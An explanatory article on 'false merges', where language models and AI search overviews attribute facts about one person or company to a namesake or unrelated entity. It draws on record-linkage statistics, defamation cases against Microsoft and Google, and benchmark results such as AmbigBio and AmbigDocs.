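# False merges of sources as a cause of confident error in large language models

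## What is a false merge?

A false merge is the error of treating information about two or more distinct things as if it were about one. Large language models can make this error with people who share a name, and also with companies, laws, periods or research findings. Statisticians who link files of records have studied the same error for decades under other names.

Suppose there are two women called Ada Thornquist. One is a geologist, born in 1958, who won a medal for mapping the seabed off Norway. The other was a bookkeeper for a building firm in Leeds until 2009, when she was convicted of fraud. A user asks a model who Ada Thornquist is, and it answers that she is a geologist, born in 1958, who won a medal for mapping the seabed off Norway and was convicted of fraud in Leeds in 2009. Anyone who checks will find records of both the medal and the conviction, but they belong to different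 women, and the answer wrongly attributes the bookkeeper's crime to the geologist. Errors of this kind have already reached the courts.

Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a real and less harmful case in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They had Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available model from Meta, write a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography gives a birth year of 1936, which is right for a swimmer of that name, and a death year of 1970, which is right for a Dick Hanley known for American football. Wikipedia supports each statement in the biography, but a reader would conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

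### Entities, mentions and names

An entity is a particular person, organisation, place or work, and a mention is a piece of text that refers to it. Chiang and Lee also use these terms, though all their entities are people with a Wikipedia page. Namesakes are distinct entities that share a name. Synonyms are different names for one entity, as when the geologist publishes under her married name after 1990.

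False merges are more likely when different things share a name. The opposite mistake, a false split, treats information about one thing as if it concerned several, and is more likely when that thing has more than one name. Doidge and Harron (2019), in *Reflections on modern methods*, give an example from hospital statistics. If an analyst links two admission records, they count as one person admitted twice; otherwise, they count as two people admitted once each. The analyst can't tell from the total which count is wrong.

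Chiang and Lee test for a false merge by counting how many individuals a reader with no outside knowledge would find in a text, and comparing that with the number of entities its facts come from. If the reader would find one person but the facts come from two, the text has merged them. A text can also discuss two namesakes without merging them. One of the model outputs that Chiang and Lee collected describes Joseph F. Smith, a president of the Latter-day Saints born in 1838, and then "Joseph F. Smith, an American politician from Pennsylvania", born in 1920, so a reader would find two men.

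### How it differs from other errors

Much writing on language models calls every false statement a "hallucination". To identify a false merge, it helps to ask whether every part of the answer could be traced to a true source, even one about a different subject. The table applies that question to four errors.

| Error | Where the parts come from | Example with the geologist |
|---|---|---|
| False merge | True sources, but about different things | She has the bookkeeper's conviction |
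| Invented fact | At least one part has no source | She wrote a textbook that does not exist |
| Copied mistake | A source about the right person, which is wrong | A misprint on a society's website makes her born in 1985, and the answer repeats it |
| Outdated information | A source about the right person, which was true once | She teaches at a university that she left in 2015 |

The test's weakness is that almost any detail is true of somebody. If a model makes up a birth year of 1961, millions of people were born that year. Calling the error a merge requires some reason to think that information about a particular other entity influenced the answer. For example, the two entities might share a name, or the model's input might include a document about the other one.

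Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, avoid this problem by studying agents, models that search and act over several steps, with a log of everything the agent has seen. An agent might compare several products, choose one and describe it. If the description includes a value that the chosen product's data do not support, researchers can check the log to see whether the value belongs to another product. Zhu and colleagues call this "cross-entity misattribution", and it is a false merge in the sense used here. Their broader term "phantom merge" also covers presenting something the user asked for as a feature of the product, and contradicting the product's data with a value that came from neither the user nor another product. In their shopping tasks, between 63% and 96% of the faulty claims, depending on the model, came from the user's wishes, so their overall rates do not show how often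 agents confuse one entity with another.

Other papers classify these errors differently. *HAD* (2025) separates fabricated entities from wrong facts about the real world, and the geologist's conviction would presumably be classed as a wrong fact, along with errors that have no source at all. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists "conflation of facts", in which a model combines distinct pieces of information into a distorted picture, separately from "misattribution", in which it credits information or a quotation to the wrong source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "amalgamated hallucinations" as wrong combinations of facts or conditions within a single prompt, which excludes anything a model merged while learning. Because these categories cover different errors, a count for one cannot be used as a count for another.

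### Entities, contexts and claims

The case of the two Thornquists is a merge of entities. Models can also merge contexts, meaning the time, place, genre or jurisdiction in which a statement holds. Suppose a tenant asks how to end a lease, and the answer takes the notice period from one country's law and the rule on deposits from another's. Both rules exist, but no country has both. A merge of genres might give a historical king a speech that a playwright wrote for him.

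A merge of claims combines findings or assertions that sources made separately. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in people over sixty, and another finds that children tolerate it well. A summary that describes the drug as "safe and effective in children" states a result that neither trial found. Both trials studied the same drug, so checking names would not reveal the error.

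Merging time periods is similar to giving outdated information. An answer that gives a firm's 2012 headcount as its current one is out of date. If it then divides this year's revenue by that headcount, it merges two periods and produces a figure for revenue per employee that was never true.

### Record linkage and its two errors

Record linkage is the task of deciding which records, in one file or several, refer to the same entity when they share no reliable identifier. The problem rarely arises in the Scandinavian countries, where each resident has one personal number for health care, tax and schooling. In Britain, the tax authorities use one number, the health service in England uses another, and education data do not reliably contain either (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017, *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*). A researcher who wants to join hospital records to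 school records therefore has to compare names, birth dates and postcodes to decide which records belong to the same person.

A false match links records of different people, and a missed match leaves records of the same person unlinked. In *Quality assessment in data linkage*, Doidge, Christen and Harron reserve "match" for the truth about a pair of records and "link" for the decision someone makes about it. This distinction is worth adopting because usage is inconsistent. *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage* notes that computer scientists use "matched" for the decision, while some statisticians use it for the truth.

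For example, if two files have 100 records each, comparing every record in one with every record in the other gives 10,000 pairs.

| | Same person | Different people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 72 (true matches) | 8 (false matches) | 80 |
| Not linked | 18 (missed matches) | 9,902 (true non-matches) | 9,920 |
| Total | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of links that are right, 72/80 or 90%. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true matches that the procedure found, 72/90 or 80%. The false-match rate is the share of links that are wrong, 8/80 or 10%, which equals one minus precision.

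These measures trade off against each other. Many linkage programs score how well two records agree and link every pair above a threshold. *Data linkage in medical research* (Harron, 2022) gives an example in which a strict threshold keeps false matches below 1% of links but misses 40% of the true matches, while a lax one finds 90% of the true matches but has a 30% false-match rate. The better choice depends on the use. Harron would want the strict threshold for a system that helps give patients their drugs, and might accept the lax one for inviting people to a screening programme.

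Authors use "false-match rate" in two senses. Some divide the false matches by the number of links, which gives 10% in the example. Others divide them by the number of pairs that truly belong to different people, which gives 8/9,910, or 0.08%. Both definitions appear even in closely related work. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* divides 636 false matches by 72,520 linked records and reports 0.9%. *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) divides 176 false matches by 77,810 true non-matches and reports 0.2%. In the second study the choice makes little difference, because the number of links, 85,163, is close to the number of non-matches.

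A false-match rate can differ enormously depending on whether the wrong links are divided by all accepted links or by all pairs that belong to different people. In a table in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, a rough first filter accepts 69,783 pairs, of which 8,412 are wrong. That is 12% of the accepted pairs, but about 0.0002% of the 3.99 billion pairs that belong to different people. *Entity Resolution with Empirically Motivated Priors* (2014) rejects the second kind of figure because virtually any method, good or bad, will score close to zero on it. That kind of figure is useful in biometrics, where software compares faces or fingerprints. *False Match Rate (FMR)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes a definition based on the share of impostor attempts that wrongly count as a match. For linked records, the share of links that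 are wrong is more informative, and "false-match rate" means that share from here on. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) uses the term "false discovery rate" when it deals with falsely linked pairs.

A single false match can produce a much larger false merge. Suppose a file holds five records about each Ada Thornquist, the geologist and the bookkeeper, and a program has correctly grouped each woman's records. It then links one of the geologist's records to one of the bookkeeper's. Doidge and colleagues explain that if record 1 belongs with record 2 and also with record 3, then 2 and 3 must belong together. The program therefore treats all ten records as belonging to one person. They form 45 pairs, of which 25 join different women, so one wrong link has reduced precision from 100% to 44%.

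Linkage researchers compare these measures to those used for the accuracy of screening tests, and apply them to pairs of records. Extending them to false merges in language models is an inference, and not a straightforward one, because a model has no file of records and doesn't list the links it makes. Someone has to work out from the text which things the model has merged.

### Where a language model's facts come from

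A language model learns by predicting text. Training software feeds it passages in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After enough text, the model can state many facts. But it does not store the documents as separate records, and no tag shows which Ada Thornquist a given sentence was about. Only the surrounding words can distinguish the two. Many products add retrieval, in which software searches for documents related to the question and places them in the model's input before it answers. This supplies newer text, which a user can check. It can also reintroduce the problem, since a search for a name may return pages about everyone with that name.

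Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Researchers measure it from the answer's wording ("certainly" or "possibly"), from the probabilities of its tokens, or from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. These measures can disagree, so anyone making a claim about confidence needs to specify which one they mean.

The thesis to test is that false merges produce errors that look well supported. The Dick Hanley biography already shows how this can happen when support is measured one fact at a time. FActScore, a widely used measure of accuracy, splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share of them that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The biography scores 100% because FActScore checks each fact separately and does not check whether they all concern the same man.

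A model may or may not also be more confident in a merged answer than in an invented one. If a merge gives one name two birth dates, the model's answer might change from one attempt to the next. But a medal and a conviction do not conflict, so a model that has merged the two Thornquists may give the same answer each time.

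## What has happened when AI search tools merged two people or companies?

Microsoft's Bing and Google Search answer some searches with a summary that a language model writes from web pages. Google calls its version an AI Overview and places it above the ordinary results, with links to some of the pages. Several people and companies have gone to court over summaries that they say attributed someone else's crimes to them. In one case the two people had almost the same full name, but in others they shared only a surname or had no name in common.

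### People who share a name

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran who lives in Maryland. Jeffrey Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the research project Knowing Machines, a Bing search for the veteran's name produced a short text that combined the two men's biographies. The text therefore attributed Jeffrey's conviction for seditious conspiracy to the veteran. The names are easy to confuse, and a law firm's summary of the complaint, Akin's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023), spells both names "Jeffrey".

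Battle, representing himself, sued Microsoft on 7 July 2023. He alleged claims that included libel, negligence and product liability, and asked for money and the permanent removal of the false information. On 23 October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2024) sent the dispute to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold without deciding whether Bing had defamed him, so the merge remains an allegation. Battle had held a Microsoft account since December 2003, and Microsoft's terms require American account holders to arbitrate disputes about its services. He objected that Microsoft had introduced new terms after he sued, and he did accept an update in October 2023. But the court found that he had also accepted the August 2022 version, which had materially the same arbitration clause.

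Google's AI Overviews attributed another man's crimes to Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert he was about to give there. MacIsaac later claimed that members of the community had complained after seeing the overviews. The National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports his claim that the overviews attributed to him a sentence for sexual assault and internet luring, and 20 years on a sex offender registry.

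The convictions seem to belong to a Newfoundland man whose surname is also MacIsaac. The musician blamed articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with his last name, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, and told Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, that this man was in Newfoundland. The National Post found that by May 2026, a search for the Newfoundland man's offences returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. This gives his account some support, but the warning may only reflect press coverage of the mix-up, so it isn't an admission by Google. Google said in general terms that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The reports don't give the other man's first name, so the two may share only a surname.

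The harm is better documented here than in Battle's case because the First Nation confirmed that it had acted on the error. It apologised publicly and described its decision as "based on incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". MacIsaac said in a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM that he had feared for his safety when he next went on stage. He speculated that he had lost an earlier concert in Mexico because of the same error, but nobody has confirmed that.

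MacIsaac filed his claim in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking at least 1.5 million Canadian dollars. He argued that Google was liable for publishing the summary, for the foreseeable repetition that led to the cancellation, and for designing a defective product. The claim also accused Google of never apologising, although in December the Lethbridge Herald (2025) had published his statement that it had apologised. He ended the suit on 29 July 2026. According to Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, the notice of withdrawal gave no reason, and no court had tested any of the claims. The withdrawal is not evidence for either side, because people drop lawsuits when they have settled, run out of money or expect to lose.

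### Merges without a shared name

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to inform for the FBI, from inside prison, on Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene wrote a memoir about it, which became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. This background comes from an opinion by Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago, quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026).

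Keene alleges that in May and June 2025 at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him. According to three of them, he was serving life without parole: one "for multiple convictions", one for the murders of three women, and one in Butner, North Carolina. The searches were about his net worth and whether he was still alive. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

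The life sentence seems to be Hall's. The parts of the court record that Reason quotes include Hall's conviction but not his sentence, his prison or the number of his victims, so the merge is an inference from how well the details fit. It seems likelier than invention, because the overviews named a specific prison town and nobody can tell Keene's story without discussing Hall. If the inference is right, the overviews merged the two men because both appear in the same true story, and a check for namesakes would have found nothing.

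The remaining overview said that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to what he pleaded guilty to. The expungement makes that statement outdated at worst. Durkin let the case go forward on the three life-sentence statements but not on this one.

A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), describes a clearer example from 2025. The *Sydney Morning Herald* credited one of its graphic designers for illustrating an article about the alleged murderer of a three-year-old girl who went missing in 1970. Google's summary took the designer's name from the article and gave it as the alleged murderer's. The only connection between the two people was that the same page mentioned both, in plainly different roles. Google corrected the error quickly.

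The same can happen to companies. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing business together with *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam. The AI overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then described the alleged scam and advised victims on what to do. PPC Land, a trade publication that quotes extensively from the later judgment, reports that the overview linked the publishers to outside firms that run subscription traps and claimed frequent name changes between the companies.

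The first page the overview cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. According to UTS, the article's warning was about another company, which really is suspected of illegal practices. None of the other links connected the publishers to such firms either. Germany's publishers' and booksellers' association supplied an affidavit that no connection existed, and Google offered no substantial argument against it. Customers had complained about the publishers in genuine reviews, but the court found that these complaints were about service and order processing, not about subscriptions that people had never knowingly taken out.

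This case falls between a false merge and an invention. The warnings came from a real source about a different company, but no source connected the two companies. In the other cases, the summary treated two people as one without saying so. Here, the summary stated the link openly by saying that the company keeps changing its name, which tells the reader that warnings about several names all concern one business. A reader could have questioned that statement, but there was no sign that it needed questioning.

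### Who is responsible for a merged statement?

If the search company is not legally responsible for a false merge, nobody is. The website that reported the Newfoundland man's convictions presumably told the truth about him, so MacIsaac would have no case against it.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled for two publishing companies and held Google directly liable for its AI overview (case 26 O 869/26). German law has long treated search engines as "indirect interferers", liable only once someone has notified them of an obvious violation, but the court held that the overview was Google's own content. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that the overview used its own words and structure and, above all, made claims that were in none of the linked pages. The victims could not sue the source websites over those claims, because they were "first compiled and disseminated by the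 search engine operator".

Google relied on two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, one from 2013 on search suggestions and one from 2018 on search results. The 2018 decision held that search engines have no general duty to check pages, because the internet would be unusable without search. The Munich judges accepted that, but said people can use the internet without AI Overviews. They also noted that Google cannot check whether every page it indexes is true, but can compare its own overview with the pages it is based on.

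That comparison would have exposed the Munich error, but it looks less promising as a general safeguard. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews using the Gemini 3 model were correct, but that the linked sources failed to back up 56% of the correct ones. Out of 100 overviews, about 51 would be correct but unsupported, and nine would be wrong. If Google withheld every overview that its links did not support, about 85% of the withheld overviews would have been correct, even if the check caught all nine errors. A company might still accept that trade-off for statements about crimes.

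Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered with a principle from German press law that a publisher is liable for a headline or teaser that makes sense by itself, even if the full article would correct it. It added that a summary everyone had to verify would not be much use.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition, and the court rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned an alleged arrangement with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. The second concerned a sentence that appeared in neither overview, though readers might have inferred it. The judges also left open whether a company's duty to check AI output might begin only when someone complains, because these publishers had complained. Google told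 The Decoder in June that the decision was "not yet final", and UTS reported in July that Google would appeal. Neither reported that Google had filed an appeal.

Reports of a second German ruling need some care. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, counts two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. But Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists three German decisions besides Munich, each on a different legal basis:

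- A Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could break competition law, but dismissed the case before it because, as PPC Land notes, the overview was not actually false.
- A Hamburg court applied personality rights to something that a chatbot had made up, also in September 2025.
- The higher regional court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law on 12 May 2026, and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

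Vetrugno does not describe any of these three cases as involving a mix-up between two people or companies. The Munich ruling is the one that bears on merges. The Hamm appeal may eventually matter more, because it could let Germany's highest civil court decide the general question.

Keene's case in the United States has reached a similar point, but the ruling decides less. On 14 September 2026 Judge Durkin refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so he did not find that Google had defamed anyone. He held only that an ordinary reader could have taken the statements as fact. Google pointed to its standard warning that overviews "may include mistakes", but Keene's lawyer had run test searches in which no warning appeared, and the judge left that dispute for later.

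Google also argued that readers could have checked the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin reasoned that a factual statement with a link to an outside source gives readers the impression that the overview is summarising verifiable facts and that they need no further research. In his view, the link to a correct page made the false statement more believable. He distinguished an earlier Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document. The journalist had received several warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, whereas someone who types a name into Google has had neither the warnings nor the experience.

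According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene counts as a limited public figure and must therefore show "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. To show this, his amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that he complained to Google three times in 2025, that Google privately apologised, and that on 15 June 2026 an overview again said he was serving a life sentence in Butner. Later overviews allegedly called him a "drug/gun dealer" and a former "kingpin". Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

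If the error did recur after almost a year, as alleged, then removing one bad summary did not remove whatever caused it. Similarly, the Munich publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. Google later argued that a revision to its system had fixed the problem, but the court was not satisfied that this would keep the statements from reappearing.

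American law has a further obstacle that German law does not. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, treats it as an open question whether this protects the companies behind chatbots. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A merged statement seems to be unprotected under that definition, because two websites may have supplied its parts but neither created the combination. This is an inference from the statute's wording, and no court decided the point in Battle's case or in the quoted parts of Keene's.

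In Canada, the equivalent question is whether the rule on links also protects Google's own summaries. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court held that linking to a defamatory page is not publishing the defamation, unless the link itself repeats or endorses it. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who was not involved in MacIsaac's case, told the National Post that he found it hard to imagine Google using this rule to escape liability for a summary it wrote itself. Because MacIsaac withdrew his case, it will not lead to a ruling on the question.

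### Why lawsuits cannot give a rate

These cases are good evidence that search tools produce merged statements and that people act on them. MacIsaac lost a concert because of one, as the organisers confirmed. But the cases can't be used to estimate how often merges happen.

Every case here involves crime or fraud, partly because people tend to sue over serious errors. Nobody is likely to sue because a summary gave a swimmer the wrong year of death, and someone wrongly credited with a namesake's medal may not complain at all. Victims also have to find out about the error and be able to pay for a lawsuit. MacIsaac learned of his overview only when the First Nation confronted him with it, and by then it might already have changed, since Google revises its overviews frequently. He said at first that he could not afford a case that might take years.

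The number of searches is also missing. The Decoder estimates that Overviews appear so often that even 91% accuracy would mean millions of wrong answers an hour. That total includes every kind of error, and Oumi's figure does not show what share of them are merges. More of the known complaints concern Google than Microsoft, but this does not show that Google's system merges people more often, since Google may answer more searches.

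It's also possible to overcount false merges. Complaints describe what plaintiffs say they saw, and reports of "libel by chatbot" include other kinds of errors. Browning recounts how ChatGPT accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist, but there is no sign that the accusation was really about someone else. To estimate how often models merge namesakes, researchers have to choose the questions and documents in advance and know which facts belong to whom.

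## How often do models merge namesakes in documents they are given?

In the main 2024 test, language models that read short documents about several namesakes merged them in roughly a fifth of their answers. The best models tested in 2026 almost never confuse two people when they are given good evidence about both and asked whether they are the same person. But nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 tests on these newer models, so it isn't known how often they merge namesakes without a warning.

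### Biographies written from mixed search results

Chiang and Lee built a test set called AmbigBio from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. They picked 500 names at random, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. For each name, a search program fetched the five 100-word passages that best matched a request for a biography. These covered 2.2 namesakes on average.

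Chiang and Lee then asked five models to write a biography "of the person" from the passages alone, with citations. The models were a 2023 version of ChatGPT, two sizes of Llama 2, and two other open models, Tulu and Vicuna. Each passage carried the title of its article, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell the namesakes apart. But "the person" implies that there is only one, and each of the two worked examples in the prompt described a single person. This may explain some of the merging, although people who type a name into a search box usually have one person in mind too.

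The biography that gave the swimmer Dick Hanley a football coach's date of death came from this experiment. Another biography describes John Hemming, a historian of the Incas born in Vancouver, but gives him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. A reader might wonder about Hanley's early death, but nothing about Hemming's education looks odd.

### Why fact-by-fact checking misses a merge

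In the formula for FActScore, *A* is the list of a text's atomic facts, |*A*| is their number, and *C* is the reference source, here the whole of Wikipedia. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, one for each person a reader would find in the text. It then matches each group to the real person whose Wikipedia page supports the most facts in it. Only that page, *C*ᵢ, counts as support for the group:

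$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{a \in A_i} \mathbf{1}[C_i \text{ supports } a]$$

Suppose a model writes a biography of Ada Thornquist that contains ten facts. Six are true of the geologist, three are true of the bookkeeper, and the model made up the last one. Wikipedia supports nine of the ten, so the FActScore is 90%. But a reader would think the text describes one woman, so D-FActScore puts all ten facts in one group. It matches the group to the geologist because her page supports more of the facts than the bookkeeper's does. Only the geologist's six facts then count as correct, so the D-FActScore is 60%.

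If the model had written the same facts but introduced "another Ada Thornquist, a bookkeeper from Leeds" before the last three, the reader would find two women, each group would have its own page, and both scores would be 90%.

The gap between the scores, 30 points in the first version, therefore measures merging. An invented fact lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the gap. The gap is the share of facts that are supported by some page but not by the page of the person they seem to describe. The measure is imperfect because a true fact about the right person may appear only in someone else's article, such as her husband's, which would widen the gap without any merge.

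*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the FActScore metric, states the assumption that pieces of information in the reference source do not conflict or overlap. Namesakes break this assumption. For example, Wikipedia gives several correct birth dates for "Dick Hanley", each for a different person.

A researcher who already knows whom the text should be about can fix this by checking each fact only against that subject's own article. *It's All Training* (2026) does this when it uses FActScore to test what models have learned about 500 Wikipedia subjects. If a model attributed a namesake's criminal conviction to the subject, it would then count as an error, but so would an invented conviction, and the score would not distinguish the two.

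Checking citations has the same weakness as FActScore. A common measure, citation recall, is the share of sentences that are supported by the documents they cite. A model could write that Hanley was born in 1936 and cite the swimmer's page, then write that he died in 1970 and cite the coach's page. Each page would support its sentence, so the biography would score 100%. A reader who followed both links might notice the different titles, but citation recall doesn't check whether the cited pages are about the same person.

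This argument is based on how citation recall works, and the experiment produced no clear example. The five models' citation recall was only 55% to 73%, so Chiang and Lee did not observe merged biographies with near-perfect citations. A model that cites well is more likely to produce such a biography, so better citations could make the remaining merges harder to spot.

### What the biographies scored

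Three freelance fact-checkers scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people a reader would find in a biography and the average number of people its facts came from.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People a reader would find | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
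| Tulu | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama almost always wrote what looked like one person's biography, but used facts about 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made it clear that there were two.

The two scores rank Llama and Tulu differently. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, so Wikipedia supported nearly everything it wrote, whichever namesake it was about. This gave Llama the higher FActScore. Tulu copied less and made more unsupported statements, but it merged namesakes less.

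The gaps are shares of facts, so they do not mean that Llama merged people in 16% of its biographies. The gap would be about 17 points if one biography in three had half its facts from the wrong person, or if every biography had one wrong fact in six.

The scores are also somewhat noisy. Two fact-checkers who labelled the same Llama biographies agreed on only 74% of the facts. Another problem with interpreting ChatGPT's six-point gap is that the number of people a reader would find in its biographies is nearly the same as the number the facts came from, so part of the gap may come from facts that the matched page omits.

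Chiang and Lee also automated the scoring, using GPT-3.5 to group the facts and ChatGPT to check them. On the same Llama biographies, the automatic gap was 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 from human scoring. That difference is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the gap, without human readers, to estimate how often a model merges namesakes. The automatic scores are more useful for comparing models, since they ranked the three in the same order as the human scores. Across all 500 names, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 86.4 and the one with 13 billion scored 86.0, so size made little difference by this measure.

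### Questions with several right answers

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) comes closer to measuring how often models merge namesakes, because it classifies whole answers. It also uses Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, but includes places, albums, temples and anything else with a shared name. Language models wrote its 36,098 questions, which have a different right answer for each namesake and an average of 2.9 answers each. Lee and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found faults in six.

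In one example, models were asked when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. They were given one passage about Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and another about Joseph R. Grundy, who served from 1929 to 1930. GPT-4 named both men and gave both sets of dates. The smallest Llama 2 model merged them, writing that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

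Lee and colleagues classify GPT-4's answer as complete and Llama's as merged. A partial answer names some of the namesakes and gives the right facts for them. An ambiguous answer gives one right fact without saying which namesake it belongs to. The last category is for models that give no answer. Partial and ambiguous answers leave people out but don't merge them.

The table shows how often five models gave complete and merged answers when they received up to five passages, all relevant. The first three columns of figures come from the same automated classification. For the last column, Lee and colleagues expanded the prompt with two worked examples of a complete answer.

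| Model | Complete | Partial or ambiguous | Merged | Merged, with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 47.3% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 46.3% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 56.4% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 66.3% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 37.0% | 21.0% | 12.8% |

GPT-4 gave the most complete answers, but without examples it merged namesakes as often as far smaller models did. It improved on the others mainly by leaving fewer people out. Two examples cut its merges by more than a third but made little or no difference to the other models. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, examples with ambiguous names did not improve the biographies, probably because those examples showed an answer about one person, whereas Lee and colleagues showed an answer that distinguished two.

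With only one relevant passage, the models produced 77% to 86% of the words in the right answer, compared with 39% to 63% when they had several. So most of their difficulty came from having several namesakes at once, rather than from reading the passages.

The rate of false merges is probably lower than the figure of about a fifth. The program searches each response for the right answers and for the words that distinguish each namesake, and labels it "merged" if it fits no other category. That label covers a response that correctly names one Grundy and then adds the other's dates without his first name. It also covers "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio", which Lee and colleagues give as an example of merging. Nobody is born in three states, so a reader would notice the error. The program's labels agreed closely with a person's on 500 responses, but the person used the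 same definitions.

### Missing answers are not merges

In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on 11 models with a dataset called WhoQA. It has 5,152 questions about namesakes, such as what the occupation of George Washington was, a name shared by the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. The questions have 3.25 different answers on average, and two people checked that the supplied passages support those answers.

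Pham and colleagues first gave the models one passage at a time, and every model answered at least 91.8% of the questions correctly. They then supplied the passages for all the namesakes together and counted a response as correct only if it included the answer for every namesake. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.8%, GPT-3.5's from 97.9% to 36.0%, and that of one version of Qwen1.5 from 95.5% to 9.9%. When the prompt included examples with conflicting answers, these three models scored 86.1%, 58.9% and 51.9%.

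These drops do not show that models merged namesakes. A model fails if it mentions only the president and leaves out the other two George Washingtons, but it passes if it merges all three into one man who was a president, an inventor and a trombonist, because all the right answers are there. The prompt without examples also told models to "give short answer only", which could lead them to pick one. Pham and colleagues read some of the answers that had missed everything and found that a large Qwen1.5 model often chose a single answer, while GPT-3.5 usually replied that several people had the name and asked which one the user meant. That reply scores zero, though it would be the best one for many users.

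Fame does not fully explain which person a model picks. Chiang and Lee found that when a model's biography covered only one of the namesakes in the passages, the model chose the one with the most-read Wikipedia page in just 45% to 55% of cases.

### What is known about newer models

No published study seems to have computed D-FActScores on AmbigBio, or counted merged answers to the AmbigDocs questions, for a model from 2025 or 2026. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, where they put 1,000 of the AmbigDocs questions to three models released in 2024. Llama 3.3 70B gave all the right answers and no wrong ones 54% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 52% and Qwen2.5 72B 41%. These figures are higher than GPT-4's 39%, but the standard was lower because models did not have to state which answer belonged to whom, so the answer that had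 one judge born in three states would pass.

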